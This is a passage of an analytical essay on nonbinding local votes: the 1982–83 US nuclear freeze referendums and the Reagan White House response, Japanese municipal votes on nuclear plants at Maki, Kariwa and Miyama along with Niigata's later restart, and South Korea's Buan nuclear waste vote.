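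Supporters tried again in January 1983, after the midterm elections. The House opened its debate on 16 March and passed a freeze resolution on 4 May by 278 votes to 149, so support had risen by 76 votes in nine months. In between, voters had defeated 26 Republicans and conservative Southern Democrats who tended to support Reagan. Even if all 26 had opposed the freeze and all their successors supported it, 50 of the added votes would remain, and higher attendance could account for up to 21 of them. Retirements and redrawn districts had also changed the membership, so the other 29 votes cannot all be attributed to members who changed their minds after the referendums.

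Amendments had also made it easier to vote yes. Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* summarises the amended text, under which the resolution would not prevent the United States from modernising and deploying weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. The text allowed one-for-one replacement of weapons, left submarines out of the freeze, and protected NATO's 1979 decision to station new American missiles in Western Europe. A member could therefore vote for both the freeze and a new missile without contradicting the text.

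A week after the House passed the freeze resolution, Congress authorised money for the MX missile. In *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a study of the White House's papers on the campaign, Maar takes this as proof that support for the freeze in Congress was "more rhetorical than meaningful." The Republican-majority Senate rejected the freeze that November.

The MX is a better test of the campaign's influence than the resolution, because Congress could stop a missile by itself. At the end of 1982, weeks after the statewide ballots, Congress refused further funds for the MX. The ballots may have contributed, but the missile also had other opponents, including Montanans who did not want it in their state. Any effect the ballots had on the refusal didn't last, because Congress reversed itself within six months.

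### Whether members followed their districts

National totals can't show whether referendum results influenced individual members. Testing that would require comparing members from places that had voted for the freeze, against it or not at all, while accounting for party and the change in the text.

Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion*, compared representatives' positions on the 1982 defence budget with opinion in their districts. He estimated that constituency opinion made a difference of almost $17 billion, about 10 per cent of the total. This is good evidence that House members respond to their voters on defence. Freeze campaigners were counting on that responsiveness, but in 1981 voters wanted a larger military, so it had helped to fund the build-up the campaigners opposed.

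Matsusaka (2025) matched 4,192 roll-call votes by state legislators with their constituents' referendum votes on the same laws, and found that legislators agreed with the majority in their district 66 per cent of the time. Random voting would have produced agreement about 50 per cent of the time. A legislator's ideology mattered more than constituents' opinion on the particular law, and Matsusaka found little support for the theory that fear of losing the next election makes legislators follow that opinion. Districts get the policies they want mainly by electing people who already agree with them. Legislators might expect voters to notice the outcome on state laws like these, so a nonbinding vote on foreign policy would, if anything, probably have less influence. The finding also fits the Freeze record, in which the House supported the Freeze only after an election had changed its members.

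Legislators also had reason to doubt that a yes vote committed voters to much. Feigenbaum, Karoly and Levy (1988) found in *When votes are words not deeds* that voting on the freeze looked more like moral expression without personal consequences than like self-interest. A defence worker who votes in her own interest should oppose a measure that threatens her job, but if she knows the vote is nonbinding, she can support peace without putting her job at risk.

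California's 1982 election illustrates the problem for campaigners. Voters passed Proposition 12 but also elected Pete Wilson, a Republican who had opposed it, to the Senate over Governor Jerry Brown, a Democrat who had supported it. Politicians could see that most voters favored the freeze, but that opposing it had not cost Wilson the seat.

### Inside the White House

The freeze campaign greatly worried officials in the Reagan administration. William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote in April 1982 that the freeze might be the administration's "most important national security opportunity and challenge." That spring he led the creation of an interdepartmental committee, the Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group. His deputy, Robert McFarlane, told Wittner in 1999 that he had chaired the group, which included members from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and other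 agencies, and had sent them around the country to speak against the freeze.

McFarlane also explained that they bothered because he feared the movement would undermine support in Congress for new nuclear weapons and become a threat in the 1984 election. David Gergen, the communications director, later said that many of his colleagues had seen the campaign as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of Reagan's defence plans. Wittner takes that remark from the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf's study of protest and arms control. Both men were speaking afterwards, but the memos from 1982 show the same anxiety.

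The staff disagreed about tactics. Red Cavaney, who handled relations with outside groups, advised against ridiculing people whose beliefs might have moral roots. He thought it would be "exceedingly difficult" to neutralise the campaign completely and suggested working through the media to reduce its momentum. James Cicconi, an assistant to the chief of staff, argued that unless the administration adopted "freeze language" it would not "succeed in co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement." His advice is explicit evidence of an intention to co-opt, which historians often have to infer from a government's behaviour.

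Others preferred to divide the coalition. *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson 2011) describes plans to use abortion and school prayer to separate the freeze's religious supporters from the secular activists who ran the campaign. An unsigned memo of December 1982 proposed using the abortion issue to take the initiative from the Catholic bishops, who had criticised the arms race. Cavaney assumed that nearly all evangelicals would support the president. A poll the following year found that they favoured a freeze by about three to one, as other Americans did.

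At a press conference on 11 November 1982, nine days after the statewide votes, Reagan tried to discredit the campaign by claiming that "foreign agents" had helped to start it, and cited two articles in *Reader's Digest*. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI and CIA had found no evidence of Soviet direction, and an FBI report declassified in March 1983 confirmed this. The accusation seems to have persuaded few people.

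### What officials were reacting to

By the time of that press conference, Reagan had already changed how he talked about nuclear war. In October 1981 he had said a limited nuclear war was possible. In a radio address on 17 April 1982 he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters he was with them. Three weeks later, in a speech at Eureka College, he made his first public proposal for cutting long-range nuclear weapons, to be negotiated in the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START). Events later in 1982 therefore cannot explain the change.

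| Date in 1982 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Vermont town meetings vote on the freeze |
| 10 March | Kennedy and Hatfield present their resolution |
| 16 April | Cavaney warns of the campaign's momentum |
| 17 April | Reagan gives the radio address |
| 18–25 April | Ground Zero Week: teach-ins and vigils in 650 communities |
| 22 April | Clark asks for a strategy involving all departments |
| 9 May | Reagan makes his START proposal at Eureka |
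| 12 June | Nearly a million people rally in Central Park |
| 5 August | The House rejects the freeze |
| 12 August | A White House memo discusses the states about to vote |
| September to November | Nine or ten states vote on the freeze |

The Central Park rally and the statewide results came too late to cause the radio address or the START proposal. Officials could have been reacting to the New England town meetings, the petition drives for the autumn ballots, the resolution in Congress, the polls, the churches, the coming Ground Zero Week or the protests in Europe. Santese lists the polls and petition drives among the reasons the White House began to take the movement seriously in 1982, but she gives most weight to Congress's new interest. The town meetings probably mattered mainly because they helped convince politicians that ordinary people in small places cared about the issue.

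Documents link the START speech to the campaign fairly directly. On 27 March the director of the government's arms control agency sent Clark a memo on how to present the decision to begin talks as "a normal incident in the process of Government". The new group discussed the president's response at its first meeting, and the speech followed its recommendations. Santese infers that Reagan was to some extent forced to announce a proposal before completing the military build-up he thought should come first.

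That inference is reasonable about the date, but it doesn't follow that the campaign shaped the content of the proposal, which called for large cuts in land-based missiles, where the Soviets were ahead. According to Maar, the historian John Lewis Gaddis writes that most observers thought the proposal was designed to produce a stalemate. Memos by public relations officials will also naturally make public relations look decisive. They show what these officials feared and how they wanted to present policy, but are much weaker evidence of what Reagan would have offered the Soviets without a freeze campaign.

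After the House defeated the resolution in August, McFarlane's White House group turned to the states that were about to hold referendums. Elizabeth Dole, who ran the public liaison office, set up a "Wisconsin Anti Freeze Effort", in which staff telephoned and wrote to the governor, sent senior speakers to the state and placed articles in newspapers. Maar found that the administration worked with an anti-freeze coalition in every state with a ballot, which suggests that it thought the votes mattered.

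The White House can't have learned much about public opinion from the votes. Its files already contained an NBC News and Associated Press poll from April 1982 in which 74 per cent of Americans favoured a mutual freeze, a higher share than the freeze later won in most states. In the same poll, 56 per cent had no opinion yet on Reagan's own disarmament policies. The public therefore liked the freeze but might still accept an alternative, and each ballot campaign gave freeze campaigners months to win people over before the administration could. John Kwapisz, a lawyer and organiser, wrote to the White House that April to warn that the focus of politics was shifting from Congress "to local communities, to the grass roots", and urged the administration to organise there too.

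Peterson argues that the White House decided to attack the Freeze head-on only after the midterm elections, and that the attack culminated in two speeches by Reagan in March 1983. The referendums took place on the same day as the midterms, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the Republican losses. Unemployment, which had reached 10.8 per cent, was an obvious cause of those losses. By January, Reagan's approval rating was down to 35 per cent.

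### Star Wars and the 1984 election

In the first speech, to evangelical Christians on 8 March, Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and said he would agree to a freeze if only he could freeze "the Soviets' global desires". The second speech came on 23 March, a week after the House began debating the resolution. Reagan used it to announce a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics soon called Star Wars.

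In the SDI speech, Reagan used the method Cicconi had recommended. While still arguing that a freeze was dangerous, he accepted the fear behind the campaign and adopted a goal more ambitious than a freeze. He invited scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" and spoke of eventually eliminating them. He tied that goal to a new military programme, which left his other weapons plans untouched. People afraid of nuclear war could now choose between a halt that depended on Soviet agreement and a shield that seemed to depend only on American science.

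It is harder to establish whether Reagan launched SDI to weaken the freeze. Some of his allies saw that use for it. In July 1982 the physicist Edward Teller wrote to him that the technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to supporters of a freeze. Gregory Fossedal of the Heritage Foundation boasted in a magazine that a missile defence system would turn the movement "inside out". Congress was also due to vote on the MX in May, which gave Reagan another reason to sound conciliatory. But the announcement surprised his secretary of state, George Shultz, and the idea of a shield appealed to Reagan because he disliked nuclear weapons. Santese thinks co-opting the movement was part of the purpose, but says only that this "seems plausible". The evidence supports little more than Peterson's description of SDI as "in part a response to the Freeze".

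The campaign's leaders believed that SDI's proposed shield would start an arms race in space and violate an existing treaty, but SDI was a research project, and without a missile or a deployment date it was hard to campaign against. They added it to some of their fact sheets but held no public events on it, according to Santese. For the rest of 1983 they concentrated on the freeze proposal and the missiles due to arrive in Europe.

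It is less clear that SDI changed anyone's mind about a freeze. Support in the 1983 polls that Wittner collected was almost the same as in 1982, although some of those polls may predate the speech. SDI could have weakened the campaign without reducing support for its proposal, by making people less afraid and the question less urgent. Gallup took its last poll on the freeze in September 1984 and after that asked about SDI instead. The campaign also suffered in September 1983, when the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, which made it harder to argue for an agreement with them. Press coverage of the movement fell sharply after that year.

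The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and nominated Walter Mondale, who supported it. Freeze Voter '84, the campaign's electoral arm, worked to defeat Reagan, but Reagan won 59 per cent of the vote and 49 states. His win shows that a president could oppose the freeze throughout his term and still be re-elected easily. It doesn't prove that Americans had rejected the freeze, because a vote for president covers many issues, as Kehler had pointed out when Reagan won in 1980. Reagan also sounded less threatening by 1984. In a speech that year, he imagined a Soviet couple and an American couple sharing a room and comparing notes about their children.

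Maar considers the campaign effective overall but thinks its popularity partly worked against it, because politicians could gain votes by endorsing the idea and then compromise on the resolution, as the House did. He quotes the peace activist and writer David Cortright, who judged that the text "fell far short" of what local activists expected. In California, supporters of the statewide Proposition 12 spent about $2 million on advertisements. One activist there complained that the money had not built networks capable of producing "100 letters at a moment's notice", the kind of pressure a member of Congress feels before a vote on weapons funding.

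The campaign could instead have opposed particular weapons such as the MX, whose funding a majority in either house could block. Forsberg had rejected that approach in 1979 as too narrow. She may well have been right that a narrower campaign would recruit fewer people, but the breadth that attracted millions of voters also let members of Congress agree with the campaign and still fund the MX.

### The dispute over the INF Treaty

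In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' short- and medium-range missiles. The treaty abolished one class of weapons and allowed the rest to continue, so it was not a freeze. Many campaigners still regard it as their achievement, but historians disagree about how much credit the campaigners deserve.

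Wittner makes the fullest case for the movement's influence. He points out that Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms control agreement his predecessors negotiated, but changed his language within weeks of the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution. In the autumn of 1983 Reagan told Shultz that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might propose to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Wittner argues that the movement and Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, constrained Reagan from both sides.

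Reagan's remark to Shultz is probably the best single piece of evidence, because he made it privately and tied his offer to arms control remaining "an issue". But it fits both political pressure and Reagan's own conviction that nuclear weapons should be abolished. Few presidents under pressure would think of abolishing them altogether, and Reagan had belonged to a group that advocated this in 1945. Paul Lettow and other historians of his presidency treat that conviction as the main cause of the later agreements. Reagan had held it for decades, so it can't explain why he changed course in 1982 or 1983, but it could explain why he went further than his advisers wanted once he had a reason to act.

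Supporters of the military build-up argue that it forced the Soviets to negotiate. Reagan expected this, and in 1981 he planned to raise annual defence spending from $162 billion to $343 billion within five years. The build-up preceded the treaty but produced no agreement during his first term. Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and signed the treaty within three years. The timing therefore fits the change of Soviet leadership better than the build-up, though the build-up may have worked slowly and given a new leader reasons to settle.

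The European protests probably influenced the treaty's terms more than the American votes did. On 18 November 1981, largely to quiet European opinion, Reagan offered to cancel the new NATO missiles if Moscow removed all its own medium-range missiles, a proposal known as the zero option. Santese finds that the administration was then much more concerned about protests in Europe than about the freeze campaign at home. Only a few dozen New England towns had voted by that time. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind the proposal, expected the Soviets to refuse and hoped to win a propaganda victory. Six years later Gorbachev accepted terms very close to the zero option, and these became the treaty.

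In an earlier thesis on the campaign, *Tra pacifismo e ambientalismo*, Santese (2014) attributes part of the disagreement to who was writing. Cold War historians focus on governments and tend to overlook protest, while peace historians sometimes treat the protests as the direct cause of both leaders' conversion. Former participants wrote most of the books on the freeze, and Wittner was a peace activist himself. Peterson objects that Wittner's account overlooks the movement's failure to influence policy in Reagan's second term, when the treaty was negotiated. Maar lists David Meyer's *A Winter of Discontent* among the works that consider the movement effective and J. Michael Hogan's *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign* among those that do not.

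The two sides disagree more about whether the freeze campaign contributed to the 1987 treaty than about its influence in 1982. The White House papers make it hard to deny that the campaign worried officials and affected how and when Reagan presented his policies. It is much harder to show that the campaign led to the treaty, because by 1987 it was in decline, was merging with another peace organisation, and no longer threatened anyone's re-election.

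Wittner argues that the movement also influenced Gorbachev, who met its leaders and later said his thinking had absorbed the demands of physicians, scientists, ecologists and antiwar organisations. Gorbachev had political reasons to flatter Western peace groups, but he also followed some of their advice, for example by halting Soviet nuclear tests before the United States did. If the campaign contributed to the treaty in this way, it was through activists who kept travelling to Moscow after the votes. The referendums had helped build the organisation those activists came from, a much more modest role than persuading Washington to accept a freeze.

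## Japanese town votes on nuclear plants

A Japanese town that votes on a nuclear plant often has more leverage than the New England towns that endorsed the nuclear freeze, because the electricity company may have to buy land from the town and will want its mayor's agreement. The New England towns owned nothing the government needed to build missiles. Three Japanese municipalities voted on nuclear projects between 1996 and 2001, and all three voted no. After Fukushima, many more residents wanted a vote, but assemblies refused to hold one.

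### How a town gets a vote, and why its consent matters

Japan has no general law on local referendums. Residents who want a referendum draft an ordinance for it, collect signatures and submit the draft to the local assembly, which can pass, amend or reject it. Enough signatures oblige the assembly to consider the draft, but don't put the question directly on the ballot as they do in Illinois. *What Is Expected from Local Referendums?* (2022) finds that residents have increasingly sought such votes since the 1990s, as a last resort against policies that seem out of line with public opinion. They seldom succeed, because the assembly would have to approve a check on its own power.

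The Local Autonomy Law ranks referendums below elected bodies and makes their results generally non-binding, even when the assembly has authorised the vote (Vogt 2016, *Alle Macht dem Volk?*).

A new reactor needs more than national permission. At the time of these votes, a project had to enter the government's plan for electric power development and pass a safety screening. The utility also had to reach agreement with local governments and everyone who held rights to the site, such as landowners. The national government had been paying host communities under three 1974 laws to make that agreement easier to get.

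### Maki

In 1965 Tohoku Electric began buying land at Maki, a coastal town of about 30,000 people in Niigata Prefecture, under the pretence of building a health resort. A newspaper revealed in 1969 that the company planned a nuclear plant. The company applied formally to the town in 1971, the government added the plant to its national plan in 1981, and the company asked for permission to build in 1982. The fullest chronology is in Nuke Info Tokyo's *Abandoned plans for Suzu and Maki Nuclear Power Plants*, from an anti-nuclear group that stresses the role of protest.

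The safety screening stopped a year later, thirteen years before the referendum. Opponents jointly owned a plot on the coast inside the planned site, and Tohoku Electric could not get it. The company had to ask for the screening to be suspended and tell the government that it was changing its siting plan.

The company also needed town-owned land next to the planned site of reactor 1's core. In 1995 a mayor who supported the plant tried to sell the land. Women from the town went on hunger strike in the entrance of the town hall and workers held a sit-in in front of the assembly hall, so the council cancelled its meeting. Residents had already held an unofficial vote, but supporters of the plant had little reason to take part and could easily dismiss the result. The same year, the council passed an ordinance for an official vote.

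The mayor resigned, and in 1996 voters replaced him with Takaaki Sasaguchi, a sake brewer from the citizens' committee that had campaigned for the referendum. He held it on 4 August. The Irish Times' *Town votes no to nuclear plant* gives the count as 12,478 against the plant and 7,904 in favour, which puts 61 per cent of valid votes against. Turnout was 88 per cent, so about 54 per cent of all eligible voters voted no, and the result was not open to the objection raised in Newfane that a few enthusiasts had spoken for the town.

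Sasaguchi said he would accept the result and refuse to sell Tohoku Electric the land, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Historic Vote, Japanese Town Rejects Nuclear Plant*. His refusal put the project on hold, but the company did not withdraw, and he could refuse only while he was mayor. In 1999, a few months before the next election, he sold the land to members of the referendum committee without asking the council. He won re-election in January 2000, and, given his platform, Nuke Info Tokyo's *News Watch* (2000) treats the win as a second vote against the plant.

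Supporters of the plant sued to reverse the sale but lost in the Niigata District Court, the Tokyo High Court and, on 18 December 2003, the Supreme Court. The Japan Times' *Public opposition dooms nuclear plant* reported that the prefecture's governor then said construction was no longer possible. Tohoku Electric abandoned the project on 24 December, the first time a company had given up a plant included in the national plan.

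The steps differ in how easily someone could have reversed them.

| Step | Effect on the project | Who could have reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents keep their plot (1983) | Halts the safety screening | The company, by changing the layout |
| The town votes no (1996) | Gives the mayor a mandate to refuse | Any later mayor, since the vote bound nobody |
| The mayor refuses to sell (from 1996) | Keeps the company off land beside reactor 1 | The next mayor |
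| The mayor sells to opponents (1999) | Takes the land out of the town's hands | The courts or the new owners |
| The Supreme Court rejects the lawsuit (2003) | Secures the sale | The new owners only |

It was therefore the sale that stopped the plant. Neither the company nor the government took the land by compulsory purchase, so private owners who refused to sell could hold up the project indefinitely, whoever won the next election.

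The vote still mattered because it gave Sasaguchi his reason for the sale. He had campaigned for letting the town decide, and if it had voted yes he could hardly have sold the land to the plant's opponents. The referendum also helped him in court. According to Nuke Info Tokyo, all three courts held that the sale was lawful as a measure to abide by the result. The courts allowed a mayor to follow an advisory vote but did not rule that ignoring one would be illegal, so the group goes too far in concluding that the Supreme Court in effect required officials to respect the popular will.

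Tohoku Electric may have been about to give up on the plant for commercial reasons, which is a reason to doubt that site control alone stopped it. Electricity demand had been growing more slowly since 1991, and the government began opening the market to competition in 1995. Earlier in December 2003, three other companies had frozen their plan for a plant at Suzu, on the same coast, where there had been no referendum. The president of one of them, Kansai Electric, blamed strong local resistance, sluggish demand and fiercer price competition. After the Maki ruling, an industry newspaper wrote that withdrawal was "one possible strategy" in an era of liberalisation, and even Nuke Info Tokyo calls the ruling "a good excuse".

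The opponents' plot of land, and later the town's land, probably delayed the plant until Tohoku Electric had little interest in building it. At Suzu, thirty years of resistance had the same effect without a vote. If demand for electricity had kept growing, Tohoku Electric would have had more reason to look for a way around the missing land, as it had tried to do in 1983.

### Kariwa and Miyama

Fewer towns followed Maki in voting on nuclear projects than observers expected in 1996. The Christian Science Monitor's *Anti-Tokyo Referendums May Spread After Town's 'No' Vote* (1996) reported that Kubokawa, Nanto, Kisei and Kushima were due to hold votes. Akio Igarashi, a law professor, told the paper that the government could not neglect the outcome at Maki and that other towns would follow. Five years later, only two more municipalities had voted, and neither was among those four. Nanto and Kisei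 shared the site of the planned Ashihama plant, which the governor of Mie Prefecture stopped in 2000 before either town had voted on it.

The village of Kariwa already hosts part of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the largest nuclear plant in the world by capacity. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), wanted to run one of the reactors partly on mixed oxide fuel (MOX), which combines uranium with plutonium and was central to the government's plan to reuse spent fuel. On 27 May 2001 the village voted on whether to allow it. Turnout was 88.14 per cent, according to *Kariwa villagers reject MOX fuel plan*, a Japan Press article from a Communist Party weekly sympathetic to the opponents. There were 1,925 votes against, 1,533 in favour and 131 for a third option, "reservations", so about 54 per cent voted no. The article attaches the totals to the wrong sides, but its headline and its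 account of the celebrations make the result clear.

This vote was a purer test of consent than the one at Maki because TEPCO already owned the site and was running the reactors, so the village had no land to withhold. The village could only make it awkward for the company to go ahead, and TEPCO did postpone using the MOX fuel. It is unknown how long the vote alone would have delayed the company, because a scandal broke the next year over faults TEPCO had concealed at its plants, and it had to shut down one reactor after another. Japan did not begin regular commercial use of MOX until 2009, at a different company's plant. The vote probably explains the first months of the delay at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa but little of the rest.

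Miyama is a town in Mie Prefecture with about 8,700 eligible voters. In February 2001, members of its chamber of commerce petitioned the assembly to invite a nuclear plant, with signatures that they said represented 64 per cent of residents. Opponents then filed their own petition. A special panel considered the two petitions for nearly six months and recommended asking the residents, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *No thanks says Miyama*.

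The town voted on 18 November. Japan Press' *Miyama townspeople in referendum say 'No' to nuclear plant plan* reports a turnout of 88 per cent, with 67 per cent against, so about 59 per cent of eligible voters voted no. If 64 per cent of the same electorate really had signed the petition for the plant, at least 23 per cent must have signed for it in the winter and voted against it in the autumn (0.64 + 0.59 − 1). Some may have changed their minds during the campaign, and others may have signed because a local employer or a neighbour was collecting the signatures. A politician who had relied on the petition would have badly misjudged the town, which is the best argument in the Japanese record for holding a secret ballot even when it is nonbinding.

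The mayor declared the argument over, but sources disagree about what the vote prevented. Japan Press writes that it forced Chubu Electric to retreat from a plant it had been planning, while Nuclear Engineering International says no plant was at stake. A town that declines to invite a reactor gives up less than one that blocks a reactor already in the national plan.

### What changed in national policy

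The Los Angeles Times' *Japan Town's Vote Expresses Opposition to Waste Plant* exaggerated when it claimed, a year after the Maki vote, that the vote had thrown Japan's nuclear policy "into disarray". When Tohoku Electric finally withdrew, Japan had more than 50 operating reactors, and the government was still determined to reuse spent fuel.

The government lost sites at Ashihama, Suzu and Maki between 2000 and 2003, and companies could not easily find replacements. Only one of the three places had held a referendum, so the shortage of sites came mainly from long local resistance, which included some votes. Officials cited the market. One at the national energy agency told the industry press in December 2003 that the link between building power plants and having a stable supply of energy had changed.

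Payments to host towns were broadly a response to local opposition. No referendum caused them, though, because the main subsidy laws were already 22 years old when Maki voted. If anything, the laws suggest that the government had long preferred to buy consent rather than drop projects.

By far the largest change in policy followed the March 2011 accident at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, after which every reactor in Japan went offline. From 2014 the government's energy plan included the goal of reducing dependence on nuclear power. In February 2025 the cabinet removed that goal and committed to making "maximum" use of nuclear power, with a target of 20 per cent of electricity by fiscal 2040, according to The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026). Reaching the target would mean restarting most of Japan's 33 reactors. The companies already own the land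 under all of them, so a town can no longer use land ownership to block a reactor, as Maki did. The remaining local check is the custom, not required by statute, of asking the host municipalities and the prefecture's governor to agree before a restart.

### Petitions refused after Fukushima

Campaigners submitted bills for referendums on nuclear plants in the city of Osaka, in Tokyo and in Shizuoka Prefecture, and each assembly rejected them. In Niigata Prefecture, which contains Maki and the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant, a civic group collected 68,353 signatures in 2012, more than the 40,000 it needed. Governor Hirohiko Izumida sent the bill to the assembly and called for revisions, but the assembly voted it down in January 2013.

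The Japan Times' *Assembly nixes Niigata nuclear referendum* (2013) reported that the two big parties gave different reasons for opposing the referendum. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) said the state must take responsibility for reactor restarts, while the Democratic Party of Japan said a yes-or-no choice could not properly reflect what people wanted. When Ibaraki's assembly debated a vote on the Tokai Daini plant in June 2020, most members likewise concluded that nuclear energy was a matter for the central government.

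The LDP's argument that the decision belongs only to the state is hard to reconcile with how restarts work. The state needs to ask the governor for his agreement, and an advisory vote would only help him decide how to answer. The objection that voters can only answer yes or no is stronger, because a resident might accept a restart once there was a better evacuation plan. Careful wording could partly solve this problem, and Kariwa had offered its voters a third answer.

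Campaigners in Niigata tried again for a referendum when a restart came close. In April 2025 a special committee of the assembly heard experts and rejected the new ordinance, and the full assembly then rejected a revised version. JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, reports that LDP members called the question too complex for a binary vote and that some members worried about the cost, which officials put at more than 800 million yen (about $5.6 million). Supporters replied that a referendum would supplement the assembly's judgement, not replace it.

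These refusals also make the earlier results harder to interpret. An assembly that expected residents to vote for a restart would have had little reason to refuse a ballot, so the refusals are some evidence that members expected to lose. The evidence is weak, since a politician can sincerely dislike referendums or their cost. Still, all three of Japan's nuclear votes ended in a no, and their results don't show how the places that never got a ballot would have voted.

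### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa restarts without a vote

Hideyo Hanazumi, Niigata's governor since 2018, had other ways of finding out what residents thought. In an online survey that the prefecture ran in late October and early November 2025, 61 per cent of people living within 30 kilometres of the plant said that the conditions for a restart had not been met, and 39 per cent said they had (Jiji Press, *Over 60 Pct Negative about Restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Plant*, 2025). The result was not an endorsement of a restart, but people who thought the conditions were unmet may still accept one later, and opinion across the prefecture may have differed from opinion near the plant.

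Hanazumi gave his consent on 21 November. He pointed out that the national regulator had passed reactors 6 and 7, and said that "vague anxieties" were not enough to halt a restart, according to JAIF's *Niigata Assembly Backs Governor Hanazumi on Kashiwazaki Kariwa Restart* (2025). Instead of holding a referendum, he asked the assembly for a vote of confidence, and had indicated that he would resign if he lost. On 22 December an LDP-led majority backed him. The motion was attached to a supplementary budget of 31 million yen for activities related to the restart, according to Argus Media's *Japan's Niigata assembly backs Tepco's nuclear return* (2025).

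The confidence vote put Hanazumi's job at risk, which a referendum would not necessarily have done. It also combined the restart and the governor's future in one question, so a member who opposed the restart but wanted to keep the governor could not express both views. The assembly that held the vote had refused eight months earlier to let residents vote on the restart.

Niigata fits poorly with the theory that local votes work by informing politicians. The governor already had the survey and consented anyway, so he would probably have learned little from a referendum. But a referendum would have been much harder to ignore, which may be why the assembly did not want one.

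TEPCO started reactor 6 on 21 January 2026, its first restart since the accident, and stopped it two days later when an alarm went off during work on the control rods. A second alarm in March caused another shutdown. The reactor entered commercial operation on 16 April, according to CNA's *Japan restarts operations at world's largest nuclear plant*. Reactor 7 has the same approval from the governor but still lacks a required antiterrorism facility, which has been delayed repeatedly, partly by a shortage of workers. Reactor 6 will also have to stop if its own facility is not ready by April 2031, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Delays Antiterror Facility Completion at Niigata N-Plant*.

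Hanazumi easily won re-election as Niigata's governor on 31 May 2026, with 554,012 votes, or 67 per cent, on a turnout of 47.4 per cent, according to Jiji Press' *Hanazumi Wins 3rd Term as Niigata Governor*. He had campaigned on administrative reform and on UNESCO's listing of the Sado gold mines, so the result is as poor a measure of opinion on reactors as Reagan's victories were of opinion on the nuclear freeze. It does show that he could approve the restart without a referendum and keep his office. Turnout was also barely more than half that in each of the Maki, Kariwa and Miyama referenda, which were directly about nuclear power.

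No reactor has restarted in Shizuoka, one of the places that had refused a referendum. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant there, and in September the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026). The national government has kept its policy of maximizing the use of nuclear power, and in July it announced plans to replace two to five reactors by the 2040s.

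## South Korean and Taiwanese votes on reactors and nuclear waste

Most of the nuclear votes in South Korea and Taiwan were unofficial. Residents organised them because their national governments refused to, and unlike the Japanese town of Maki, they had no land to withhold from the developer. South Korea later made local votes part of its official search for a waste site, which makes it a rare case for testing whether an unofficial vote changed national procedure.

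### Buan and the island of Wido

In 1986, the South Korean government began looking for a site for its reactors' waste. Huh (2013), in *Justice, Democracy and the Siting of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, describes how officials chose a place, announced it and then defended the choice against residents. Every attempt failed, including one on the island of Gulupdo, which the government gave up on in 1995. It cited earthquake faults, though Huh thinks fierce local opposition was the main reason.

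By 2003 the government was offering any host of a nuclear waste site 300 billion won (roughly $250 million) and a particle accelerator. In a June notice, *원전수거물 부지 선정 최종방침 발표* (2003), the Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy invited mayors to apply by 15 July and promised to hold residents' votes at the end of that month if none did. The mayor of Buan, a county on the west coast, applied on 14 July, so the ministry did not need to hold the votes.

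The mayor offered Wido, an island of 1,300 people 15 kilometres offshore, as a nuclear waste site. Four-fifths of the islanders had signed in favour after officials unofficially suggested that each household might receive 500 million won. The government later withdrew that idea, and had never offered mainland residents anything comparable. The county assembly rejected the application by seven votes to five, but the mayor submitted it anyway. The government then announced that the island would also temporarily store spent reactor fuel, which is far more radioactive than the waste islanders had expected. Huh considers this announcement the decisive provocation.

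On 25 July, the day after the ministry confirmed the site, 12,000 people demonstrated in a county of about 70,000. Crowds of 1,000 to 3,000 gathered by candlelight every night until the following February. Parents kept their children out of school for almost 40 days, protesters blocked highways, and in September people at a public meeting seriously injured the mayor in an attack. The government eventually sent 8,000 riot police. About 500 residents and 200 officers were hurt.

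Both sides refused an official vote at different times. The minister for government administration proposed one on 1 August, but the industry ministry would not reopen its decision, and protest leaders saw no reason to vote on a site they had never asked for. By autumn the two sides had agreed to a vote in principle but were arguing about the date. The government wanted to wait until after the general election in April 2004, which residents saw as stalling. One newspaper predicted that 88 per cent of residents would oppose the site.

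Residents held their own vote on 14 February 2004, although the government had called it illegal. A Korean history of the later waste site, *30년만의 결실 경주 방폐장 준공의 역사적 의의와 향후 전망*, reports that 37,524 of 52,108 eligible voters took part and 91.9 per cent voted against. About 66 per cent of the electorate therefore voted no, so the site would have lost even if everyone who stayed at home had supported it.

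### Whether Buan's vote changed the procedure

The same history credits the vote with ending the Wido plan. Huh says more cautiously that it influenced the government's decision to withdraw.

The Buan vote could not have caused the change in national procedure, because the change came first. On 10 December 2003, three weeks after the worst clash, the government announced that residents would have the final say on any future site. The industry minister resigned the next day. Parliament passed a general law on local referendums later that month, and the government opened applications under the new procedure on 4 February 2004, ten days before Buan voted.

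The protests explain the timing much better. They don't fully explain why the government chose a vote, since earlier protests had defeated proposed sites without leading to one. Buan residents had been pressing for an early referendum since talks with the government began in late October, about six weeks before the announcement, and their demand may have shaped what the government offered. But the ministry had already included residents' votes in its June notice, before the large demonstrations began, so even that influence is uncertain.

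The vote made the Wido plan harder to revive. Officials and most of the national press had blamed outside agitators for the unrest, but that explanation was difficult to defend after two-thirds of the electorate voted no. The new procedure would have required a residents' vote on the site anyway, and the plan would almost certainly have lost, so Buan's own ballot probably hastened the end of a plan that was already failing.

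### Gyeongju and the competition of 2005

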